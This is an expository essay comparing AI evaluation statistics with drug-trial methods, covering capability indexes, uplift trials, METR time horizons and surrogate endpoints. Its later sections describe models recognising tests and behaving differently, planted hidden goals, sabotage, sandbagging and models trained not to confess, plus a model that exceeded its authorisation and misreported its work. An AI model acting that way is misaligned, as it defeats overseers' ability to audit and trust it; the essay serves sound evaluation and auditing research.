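New benchmarks appear as models master the old ones, which makes it hard to compare this year's models with those of three years ago. A composite capability index combines many benchmarks into one scale. The research group Epoch AI builds its index with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams in which different people answer different questions. In Epoch's version, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

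score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A computer estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, and the statistician chooses the zero point and the unit.

Suppose model A scores 73% on an old benchmark and model B scores 73% on a new one. They have no test in common, but model C took both and scored 88% on the old one and 50% on the new one. If a is 1 for both benchmarks, C's capability is two units above the old benchmark's difficulty and equal to the new one's. The new benchmark is therefore two units harder, and B is two units more capable than A.

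This comparison links A and B only through model C. If C had seen some of the old benchmark's answers during training and would have scored 73% without them, the true gap between A and B would be one unit instead of two. A single contaminated score distorts the results less when there are many models and benchmarks. But if most recent models have seen the old questions, the errors are all in the same direction.

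An index like this is one way to look for the doubled rate of progress in Anthropic's threshold. Raw percentages would be misleading, because capability that rises by one unit a year might produce scores of 50%, 73% and then 88% on the same benchmark, so steady progress would look like a slowdown. Even on a good scale, a doubling is hard to detect quickly. Suppose capability normally rises by 10 points a year, and two models released six months apart differ by 7.5 points, an annual rate of 15. If each model's capability has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the annual rate goes from about 7 to 23, which includes both the normal rate and its double. Anthropic would have to wait for more models or rely on judgement.

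The index also assumes that a single number can describe a model's capability. That may be roughly true of mathematics and programming, which have tended to improve together, but it is a poor assumption when a release decision concerns one specific danger. For example, if a model's Chinese developer removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, the model could be much less dangerous than its index suggests. An index of general capability also does not measure whether a model stays within its authorisation and reports its work accurately, and GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on both.

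### Randomised uplift trials

Several release thresholds are based on how much a model helps a person, but benchmarks and cyber ranges test the model alone. An uplift trial measures that help directly. Researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without the model, much as a drug trial assigns patients to a drug or a placebo.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, people who also have the model, and the model alone. The model-alone condition shows whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. Their main statistic, the uplift ratio, is average performance with the model divided by average performance without it. If 10% of participants succeed with a search engine and 50% succeed when they also have the model, the ratio is 5.

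A ratio is useful because it doesn't depend on the unit of measurement, but the same ratio can be much harder to detect in some situations than in others. The table shows roughly how many people a trial needs in each group for a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift, at two significance levels.

| Success without the model | Success with the model | People per group, level 0.05 | People per group, level 0.005 |
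|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 28 | 43 |
| 2% | 10% | 223 | 340 |

The ratio is infinite if nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability, which deserves the highest level of scrutiny. But an infinite ratio can easily occur by chance in a small trial. If the model gives no help and the true success rate is 2% in both groups, a trial with 20 people in each group will still produce an infinite ratio about 22% of the time.

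Participants may also fail to follow the rules. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists threats that drug trials seldom face, such as a developer updating the model partway through the study, or people in the control group secretly using AI. In the trial where success rises from 10% to 50%, suppose a quarter of the control group uses the model. The control group's success rate doubles to 20%, and the measured ratio falls from 5 to 2.5, which makes the model look safer than it is.

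Researchers can't ask people to make a real biological weapon, so participants do a harmless substitute task. As with a surrogate endpoint in medicine, success at the substitute may not predict success at the real thing. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking how well a substitute predicts performance on other safe tasks that resemble it, and propose that it should explain at least a quarter of the variation. That threshold is low, and researchers must still assume that a substitute that predicts performance on safe tasks also predicts it on dangerous ones.

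Trials with human participants can take months, by which time the developer may have a newer model. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose predicting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to earlier models. They would run new trials as spot checks or when the prediction is worrying. The prediction will be wrong if a new model helps people in ways that older ones did not.

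The two papers differ on how much evidence a trial should require. *Principles and Guidelines* sets the significance level for new causal claims at 0.005, to avoid announcing effects that later disappear. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer 0.05 with at least 95% power, because they consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm. Their reasoning is more convincing for a release decision. In a drug trial, strict control of the Type I error rate protects patients from a company that wants to find an effect. An AI developer usually hopes to find no uplift, so a stricter significance level makes it easier to get the result it wants.

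A trial that finds no significant uplift may have been too small to detect it, and Vaccaro and colleagues criticise past studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for inadequate sample sizes. Suppose 3 of 30 people succeed without a model and 5 of 30 succeed with it. The success rate is about 1.7 times as high with the model, a difference that is far from statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.4 to 6.4, so the trial has not ruled out a fivefold uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers who claim a model is safe to use an equivalence test, which requires the confidence interval to fit inside limits chosen in advance. This trial would fail an equivalence test with an upper limit of 5.

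## What can simulation show about an AI evaluation statistic?

Simulation carries over to AI evaluation more directly than any other check used on statistical methods for drug trials. A benchmark score or a time horizon is calculated from a list of passes and fails, and a statistician can choose a true value in advance and have a computer generate such a list from it. The calculation is the same whether the list comes from a language model or a random-number generator.

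### Thirty questions

Suppose a model's true accuracy on one type of question is 95%, and a tester asks it 30 independent questions of that type. The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/30), where s is the share of correct answers. Only 31 scores are possible, so anyone can work out the interval's coverage by hand.

If the model gets between 25 and 29 questions right, the interval contains the true accuracy of 95%. If it gets 24 or fewer right, the whole interval lies below 95%, but this happens only about 0.3% of the time. If it gets all 30 right, s(1 − s) is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if the tester had proved that the model never makes a mistake. The chance of a perfect score is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, so the "95%" interval contains the true accuracy only 78% of the time.

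Better intervals have existed for decades. The Wilson interval contains every accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that accuracy rather than from the score. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. A simple Bayesian interval starts from a prior in which every accuracy is equally plausible.

| Interval | Result after 30 out of 30 | Coverage when true accuracy is 95% |
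|---|---|---|
| Usual normal formula | 100% to 100% | 78% |
| Wilson | 88.6% to 100% | 94% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 88.4% to 100% | 98% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 88.8% to 99.9% | 94% |

When the true accuracy is 70%, the usual formula has 95% coverage with the same 30 questions. A statistician who simulated only that scenario would have approved the formula. Safety tests often produce scores near 0% or 100%, where its coverage is worst.

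Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran this kind of check in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one generated 200 artificial evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. The usual 95% interval uses a normal formula, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. With 100 questions, it contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well at every size. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers, did badly in small samples, partly because resampling a perfect score always gives another perfect score.

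The 92.5% figure is the average coverage over all accuracies, and coverage can be much lower at a particular accuracy. For a model with a true accuracy of 99%, the usual interval from 100 questions contains the true accuracy only about 63% of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions in groups, such as several about one passage. In small samples, even the clustered standard error that Miller recommends gave intervals that were too narrow. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. Part of that success was to be expected, because the simulation used the same prior and data model as the analysis, which guarantees that exact Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. But when they tried different design priors, the Bayesian intervals generally had coverage no worse than the normal ones.

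A method can also fail just outside the range its inventors tested. The main simulations by Bowyer and colleagues used at most 100 questions. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reports that a Bayesian method for comparing two models on the same questions, apparently the one from Bowyer and colleagues, deteriorates beyond about 125 questions.

Arawjo used simulation to choose the default methods in evalstats, a free software package for small evaluations, and then tested the package as a whole, because methods that work separately can fail in combination. The simulations also exposed a problem with using a language model as a judge to score answers. Suppose two models both answer 70% of questions correctly. The judge accepts every correct answer, but also accepts 5% of the first model's wrong answers and 15% of the second's, perhaps because the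 second sounds more confident. The judge scores more than 95% of answers correctly, yet the models end up with 71.5% and 74.5%. With 4,000 separate questions for each model, an ordinary test would wrongly show the second to be better about 86% of the time. Arawjo recommends having people label a sample of the answers and using those labels to estimate and correct for the judge's bias.

### Two meanings of accuracy

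Before simulating an interval's coverage, the statistician has to define the quantity it should cover, called the estimand. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two estimands. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

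Suppose a model always gets the same 80 of 100 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, because running the test again would change nothing. The estimate of its generalised accuracy is also 80%, but with a standard error of 4 points, because a different 100 questions might have been easier or harder.

The best interval for one estimand can be poor for the other. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the mathematics platform MathArena, kept each benchmark fixed and simulated 1,000 new evaluations with four attempts per question. A normal interval that pooled all the attempts had 96.0% coverage. The Wilson interval, which did well for Bowyer and colleagues, had 98.8%, so it was wider than necessary. An interval built from question-by-question estimates had only 87.8%, because four attempts are too few to estimate the success rate on each question reliably. A model that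 solves a question 80% of the time will get all four attempts right in 41% of evaluations, and will then look perfectly reliable on that question.

Some AI researchers now use the medical procedure directly. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) uses ADEMP, Morris and colleagues' scheme for planning simulations. It also reports Monte Carlo uncertainty, which most of the medical articles that Morris and colleagues reviewed left out.

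### Hierarchical models

Evaluations often cover several areas with few questions in each. Analysing each area separately gives noisy estimates, while combining them all hides real differences. Partial pooling with a hierarchical model is a compromise between the two. The model treats the areas' true accuracies as draws from a common distribution and pulls each area's estimate towards the overall average.

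In a simplified example, a model's overall accuracy is 70%, and its true accuracies in different areas have a standard deviation of 10 points. The model gets nine out of ten questions right in one area. The standard error from ten questions is about 14.5 points, so the area's own score gets a weight of 10²/(10² + 14.5²), or 0.32, and the estimate for that area is 76%. With the same score on 1,000 questions, the estimate would be nearly 90%. If the standard deviation between areas were only 3 points, the estimate from ten questions would be 71%. When data are scarce, the estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumed spread between areas.

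*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a package of such models from AISI, intended especially for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. In its first example, the prior makes a standard deviation of more than about 5 points between areas unlikely, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. The test had 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, enough to override the prior. A rough calculation suggests that with 20 questions in each area, the same prior would have pulled the two estimates to within a few points of each other. Luettgau and colleagues do advise users to check beforehand whether their priors imply sensible results.

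They checked their models with diagnostics, which showed whether repeated random searches had settled on the same answer, and with an information criterion, which estimated how well each model would predict new data. The second check was useful on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. The agents usually either passed every attempt at a task or failed every attempt, and a model that gave each task its own success rate fitted much better than one that did not. Neither check measures coverage. The searches can agree on a wrong answer if the model is wrong, and the best of three models may still be bad.

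A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared hierarchical models with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. The hierarchical estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This is encouraging, but a strong prior can also keep an estimate stable around a wrong value.

NIST tested a similar approach on real results from 22 language models and on simulated results. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises work by Keller and colleagues, a "well specified" hierarchical model gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, with less uncertainty. A developer also needs to know what happens when the model is badly specified. Hierarchical models like this one usually assume that question difficulty follows a bell curve, so an obvious scenario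 to simulate is a benchmark like GAIA, where most tasks are either very easy or nearly impossible for the agent.

Another assumption is that the questions are grouped correctly. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray infer the groups from the similarity of the questions' text instead of asking the analyst to supply them. On tests of resistance to malicious prompts, they report 4% to 73% reductions in average error.

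### A simulation plan for the time horizon

METR's time horizon is harder to check by formula, because it depends on a curve, a set of tasks and an estimate of how long each task takes a person. A statistician could invent a model with a horizon of, say, eight hours and give each artificial task a true length. A computer would use the true lengths to simulate passes and fails. The statistician would then apply METR's method to those results, using recorded lengths that contain errors instead of the true ones. After thousands of repetitions, the statistician could compare the estimated horizons with eight hours.

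METR published the information needed to make simulated errors in task length realistic. In a sensitivity analysis in March 2026, it estimated that 80% of individual people's times are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task and a researcher estimates its length instead, the factor is about four.

Random errors like these do not simply cancel. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths tend to be ones whose lengths METR has overestimated, just as the winning dose in a trial tends to be one that was lucky. Suppose the true lengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 15 minutes, with about two-thirds of tasks between one minute and three hours. If one person has timed each task, the recorded lengths spread more widely than the true ones, and the fitted horizon moves away from the centre by the same proportion:

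log(measured horizon / 15 min) = log(true horizon / 15 min) / λ,

where λ is the share of the variance in recorded lengths that comes from real differences between tasks, here about 0.91. A true horizon of eight hours would come out as about 11 hours, and a true horizon of one minute as about 46 seconds. Strong models would look too strong and weak ones too weak, so progress would look slightly faster than it was.

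The plan also needs a scenario with an unrepresentative set of tasks. The statistician could invent a model with an eight-hour horizon on tidy tasks and a two-hour horizon on messy ones, then test it only on tidy ones. If the decision concerns messy work, the estimate will be four times too high. Other scenarios should include a model that sometimes fails trivial tasks and one whose horizon is near the length of the longest task in the set.

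### What METR and its critics found

METR has found some of these problems in its real results. Until March 2026, its software contained a penalty that made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Running the software on simulated models with known horizons could have revealed the error before publication.

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which was better than its real performance, the estimate fell to nine hours. METR's curve assumes that success on very short tasks is almost certain, so a few failures on them make the curve shallower. With no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain its other end, the shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Because the estimate can fall when a model's performance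 improves, it is a poor basis for a fixed release threshold.

Fitting other reasonable curves changed this model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Using only tasks that METR had never published reduced the 50% horizon to about seven hours. Most of that difference came from a few optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

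METR also estimated the effect of errors in task length using SIMEX, in which an analyst adds increasing amounts of artificial error to the data, records how the result changes, and extrapolates back to the result with no error. This suggested a horizon of about 7.6 hours, but the extrapolation is very uncertain because adding about as much error as the data already contained sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analysis choices.

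Outside critics have objected to the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. A METR author, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. One of the main authors wrote in January 2026 that the true figure could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

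METR argues in its defence that the trend matters more than any single model. When METR enlarged the task set, the long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days (METR, 2026), although the new trend reused the old estimates for the three earliest models. This argument supports a forecast well but is weak support for a release decision, which depends on one model's time horizon. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

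Another dispute was about how to define an 80% horizon. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argued that METR overstated these horizons about tenfold, because its figures described tasks of typical difficulty for their length rather than random tasks. Suppose a model succeeds 98% of the time on half of all one-hour tasks and 50% of the time on the other half. It would succeed 74% of the time on a random one-hour task, but 87.5% of the time on one of typical difficulty, halfway between the two groups in log-odds. One hour is therefore within the model's 80% horizon only under the typical-task definition. A METR author replied that METR's method is closer to the random-task version, and that its figure for the latest model in the analysis was 42 minutes, compared with the critic's 110 minutes for typical tasks and five minutes for random ones. Simulation could settle part of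 this argument, because the statistician would know both true horizons and could see which one METR's method recovers.

### Which mistake is worse?

A simulation needs to count the errors that matter for the decision. In a drug trial, the null hypothesis is that the drug does not work, so limiting the Type I error rate limits how often a useless drug passes. An AI developer who takes as the null hypothesis that a model is safe, and withholds it only if tests show otherwise, puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. The usual 5% limit on Type I errors then controls how often a safe model is delayed, but not how often a dangerous one is released, which is a Type II error.

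If releasing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than withholding a safe one, the null hypothesis should be that the model is dangerous. Drug sponsors reverse the burden of proof in a similar way when they want to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it complies with 5% or more of harmful requests, and tests it on 100 independent ones. At the 5% significance level, a developer who presumes the model is safe will withhold it only if it complies with ten or more requests, while one who presumes it is dangerous will release it only if it complies with at most one. The table shows how often each rule releases a model.

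| True compliance rate | Released if presumed safe | Released if presumed dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | almost 100% | 40% |
| 5% | 97% | 4% |
| 8% | 72% | 0.2% |

The second rule also blocks most models with a true rate of 2%, which are acceptable by the developer's own standard. With a larger test of 500 requests, the same approach would release such a model about 97% of the time. Because the second rule presumes that a model is dangerous, it gives the developer a reason to test more, whereas under the first rule a small test makes it easier to release a dangerous model.

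The null hypothesis also changes how much a bad interval matters. A developer might release a model if the upper end of its 95% interval is below 5%. With 30 requests and the usual formula, a model that complies with none of them gets an interval from 0% to 0% and passes. A model whose true rate is exactly 5% would pass this way 21% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. The upper end of the Wilson interval is 11.4% even when the model complies with none of the requests, so no result from 30 requests could clear it.

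Luettgau and colleagues propose treating two models as equivalent in performance if the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. Suppose an old model complied with 50 of 1,000 harmful requests and a new one with 1 of 20. The models' Bayesian intervals are roughly 4% to 6.5% and 1% to 24%, so the rule declares them equivalent, although the new model might comply almost five times as often. A claim of equivalence should require evidence that the models are similar, but testing the new model less widens its interval and makes the claim easier to reach. An equivalence test with a limit chosen in advance avoids this problem.

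### Whether the tasks measure the risk

A simulation can show how far off a time horizon would be if messy work were four times harder for a model than tidy work, but not whether four is the right number, because the statistician chose that number. Checking it requires evidence from other kinds of task. When METR applied its method to tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

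Automatic scoring may also miss flaws in an agent's work. METR reports that agents do substantially worse when it assesses their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. A simulation that started from the automatic passes and fails would have treated those results as correct.

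## What can stand in for ground truth when a model's real risk is unknown?

Nobody knows a drug's true effect during a trial either, but trials have two advantages that AI evaluations usually lack. Randomisation makes the groups differ only by chance, even in ways nobody has measured, and the standard error accounts for this. Researchers can also usually observe the outcome itself, such as strokes or deaths, and if an early trial gave a false impression, a larger one will probably correct it.

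AI developers rarely have both a randomised comparison and real outcomes before a release, because the public hasn't used the model yet. An uplift trial does randomise people, but it measures how they perform on a harmless task instead of the dangerous outcome. Some outcomes stay hidden even after release. For example, if a model misreports its work convincingly, the user may never find out.

### Fewer extra heartbeats, more deaths

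Medicine has long experience of what can go wrong when researchers measure a substitute for the outcome. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients are more likely to die suddenly, and *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that the extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Doctors therefore had good reason to expect that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives.

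The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs reduces deaths. Its researchers first gave each patient a drug and used a portable monitor to check that the extra beats had become rarer. A drug worked for 1,727 patients, 75% of those recruited, and the researchers randomised these patients to a drug or a placebo. According to *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died within an average of ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

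The heart monitors worked correctly, and the drugs did suppress the extra beats. A larger study that measured only heartbeats would therefore have made doctors more confident in them, even though the drugs were killing people.

A smaller trial of a similar drug, lorcainide, had both kinds of data. By the sixth week, 9 of 48 patients on the drug had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. Among the patients who still had heart recordings, 2 of 24 on lorcainide had severe rhythm problems, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The investigators concluded that lorcainide was effective against irregular rhythms, and noted that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* criticises such comparisons because the surrogate, here irregular rhythms, is measured only in a subgroup already selected by the main outcome, here survival.

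To validate a surrogate endpoint, statisticians need evidence that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. A correlation among untreated patients isn't enough. Suppose 10% of patients with frequent extra heartbeats die within a year, compared with 4% of patients without them. A drug could remove the extra beats but cause a fatal heart rhythm in 8% of patients. Even if removing the extra beats lowered the risk of death from other causes to 4%, about 12% of patients would die.

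The most direct evidence comes from a set of randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. If the drugs that improved the surrogate most also prevented the most deaths, statisticians can use those trials to predict the next trial's outcome from its surrogate and to estimate the likely error. The prediction is most reliable for similar drugs in similar patients. CAST's result also has a context of use, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the result from heart attack patients to people with quite different heart conditions.

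### Benchmarks as surrogates

A benchmark score is a surrogate whenever someone uses it to predict how a model will behave in practice. By the medical standard, a developer would need evidence that changes that improve a model's score also improve its behaviour. Comparing existing models can't establish this. Larger models might score higher on a safety benchmark and also behave better, but training a model on questions like those in the benchmark may improve only its score.

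*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that after one software update to an AI agent already in use, an index of the agent's quality rose by 0.20 standard deviations, while its rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. The comparison is between two batches of conversations before the update and two after it, so something else may have caused the changes. Still, anyone who watched only the index would have thought the agent was getting better.

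Bean and colleagues found evidence of construct validity for only about half of the benchmarks they reviewed, and they published a checklist to help designers provide such evidence.

One way to get such evidence is to give models real work and have people grade it. Epoch AI did this with tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led this test in October 2026, scoring 65% on average. They were also close on Epoch's capability index, at 166 and 164. Despite this near-tie, Claude Fable 5.1 was three points ahead on software engineering, as Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

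A month later, Epoch tested the models' successors. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In October the index was a good guide to which model would do better on the real tasks, but in November it was a poor one. Grading by hand has errors of its own, and one research group's tasks don't represent all work. But Hong and colleagues give plausible reasons for a gap between benchmark scores and real work: benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them.

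### When the model recognises the test

Trial designers can usually assume that the drug itself works the same way inside a trial as outside it, because a blood-pressure tablet, for example, cannot detect that it is being tested. Patients do know they are in a trial and may take their tablets more reliably as a result, but this affects both groups, and the placebo keeps patients from knowing which group they are in.

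A language model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Suppose a model complies with 1% of the harmful requests it classifies as tests and 10% of those it classifies as real. If it classifies 95% of test requests correctly, its measured compliance rate will be 1.45%. If it also classifies 95% of real requests correctly, its compliance rate in real use will be 9.55%.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested at OpenAI whether GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it which kind each was. It identified nearly all the transcripts from conventional tests and mistook only about one in twenty real conversations for a test. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions.

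This shows that the model could tell the difference when asked, which doesn't prove that it behaved differently. But its reasoning referred to being tested or overseen far more often in alignment tests than in real conversations. An automated monitor also judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in simulated real use. A developer can't rule out the effect just because the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test, since a model might respond to clues that it is being tested without mentioning them.

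### Planting a known fault

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that the truth about naturally arising misbehaviour is often unknown. Some researchers therefore train a fault into a model on purpose and ask other people to find it. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. Because the researchers know what the fault is, they can count how often an audit finds it.

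In a game Anthropic ran in 2025, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden aim of exploiting errors in its scoring. People who know the answer can't play the same game again, so researchers also use AI agents as auditors. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one such agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Even if those ten were a random sample of everything that could go wrong, which they were not, the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate would run from 35% to 93%.

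Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of models, *AuditBench*, by planting 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that described it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess. One model for each combination made 56. An auditing agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if a judge accepted any of them.

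The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to complete. Each figure comes from 896 runs, but the runs cover only 14 behaviours, so the success rate on a new behaviour is much more uncertain than one would expect from 896 runs.

How the researchers planted a behaviour affected the agent's success about as much as which tools it used. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which type is most like a future model with a fault that nobody planted. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden fault, and an audit with no false positives finds nothing. That chance falls to about 4.5% if the audit detects 58% of faults, but only to about 8% if it detects 22%.

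Real audits sometimes accuse harmless models. AuditBench can't be used to measure how often, because every model in it has a planted behaviour, but two other auditing games included harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reported the first in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two harmless versions. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours. With only three saboteurs, a perfect result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29%.

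The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it combined thousands of them. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score nine points higher than normal on a ten-point scale, the average rises by less than 0.1. An average can therefore be an unbiased estimate of typical behaviour and still be the wrong statistic for finding sabotage. The human caught the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

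The other game, at AISI, was about sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. One team trained some models to underperform and gave harmless ones odd habits that might attract suspicion. The testers misclassified most of the models, missing some sandbaggers and wrongly accusing some harmless models. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) say in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that they could not estimate a detection rate with so few models and only one team of testers.

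Detection rates for planted faults are useful only if those faults resemble natural ones. Training a model on one narrow trait can leave unusual traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models trained this way by comparing their internal activity with that of the originals. If natural faults leave fainter traces, tests on planted faults will overstate how well auditors detect natural ones.

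But crude training can also make auditors look worse. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 models that another team had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. On average, the models kept only 86% of the original model's score on a test of conversation, and 47% on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues then used a gentler method to train in the same rules, which recovered much of the loss. One auditing tool, which shows the words a model seems likely to produce partway through its calculation, improved most at revealing the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

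Since the two problems push in opposite directions, an auditor can't treat the detection rate for planted faults as either a minimum or a maximum for natural ones. Wang and colleagues suggest making planted models more realistic by averaging their internal weights with the original model's:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights.

A smaller q preserves more of the original model but weakens the planted behaviour. The original may not be the right comparison, because a model that became deceptive during ordinary training might differ from its predecessors in ways nobody has seen.

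### Predicting the answer before it arrives

Drug regulators face a related problem with studies that compare patients' medical records instead of randomising patients. People who were prescribed a drug may have been healthier or sicker than those who weren't, and no statistical method is guaranteed to correct for every difference. In *Are novel, non-randomised analytic methods fit for decision-making?*, Eichler, Koenig and colleagues propose testing these methods much as companies test a drug, with a controlled study that follows a plan agreed in advance.

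For example, a company runs an ordinary randomised trial. Before anyone knows the results, statisticians plan a second analysis that compares the drug group with similar patients from medical records rather than with the placebo group. When the trial ends, they check whether the two comparisons agree. If they had known the trial's result first, they could have adjusted the second analysis until it matched, which Eichler and colleagues compare to painting the bull's eye around the arrow.

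A company might fear that a failed test of a method would damage its drug, so Eichler and colleagues want an agreement that the test can "neither jeopardise nor rescue a product". They would use new methods first for decisions where a mistake does less harm, then extend their use as evidence accumulates. EMA's *How to ensure that novel analytic methods are fit for decision-making* warns developers that they will have to build tests of new methods into the plans for some new medicines.

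The RCT-DUPLICATE project similarly used American insurance claims to imitate 32 randomised trials. The claims could capture most or all of each trial's key features. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, an exploratory analysis of the project, attributes much of the disagreement between the trials and their imitations to differences in design. The project also defined in advance what counts as agreement. *Cardiovascular outcomes of semaglutide and tirzepatide for patients with type 2 diabetes* lists the project's four measures of agreement, which can give different answers.

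Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 5 mmHg and a study of medical records finds a reduction of 0.5 mmHg, each with a standard error of 2 mmHg.

| Measure of agreement | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Both estimates favour the same treatment | Agree |
| Standardised difference | The gap is less than 1.96 times its standard error | Agree (1.59) |
| Estimate | The records estimate is inside the trial's 95% interval | Disagree (1.1 to 8.9) |
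| Statistical | Both whole intervals are on the same side of zero | Disagree |

If the records study had a standard error of 1 instead of 2, the standardised difference would rise to 2.01 and the studies would disagree on that measure too. Less precise data make it easier for studies to agree, just as they make it easier to claim that two models are equivalent. Anyone testing a method should therefore also require a minimum precision.

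*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a review of studies that imitated trials, found agreement of 79% on the standardised difference and 69% on the estimate. In *Target trial emulation in oncology*, 15 of the 21 imitations (71%) agreed with their trials on the estimate, but only 9 of those also met the statistical criterion. These nine had typically reproduced 80% of the trial's eligibility rules, compared with 52% for the others.

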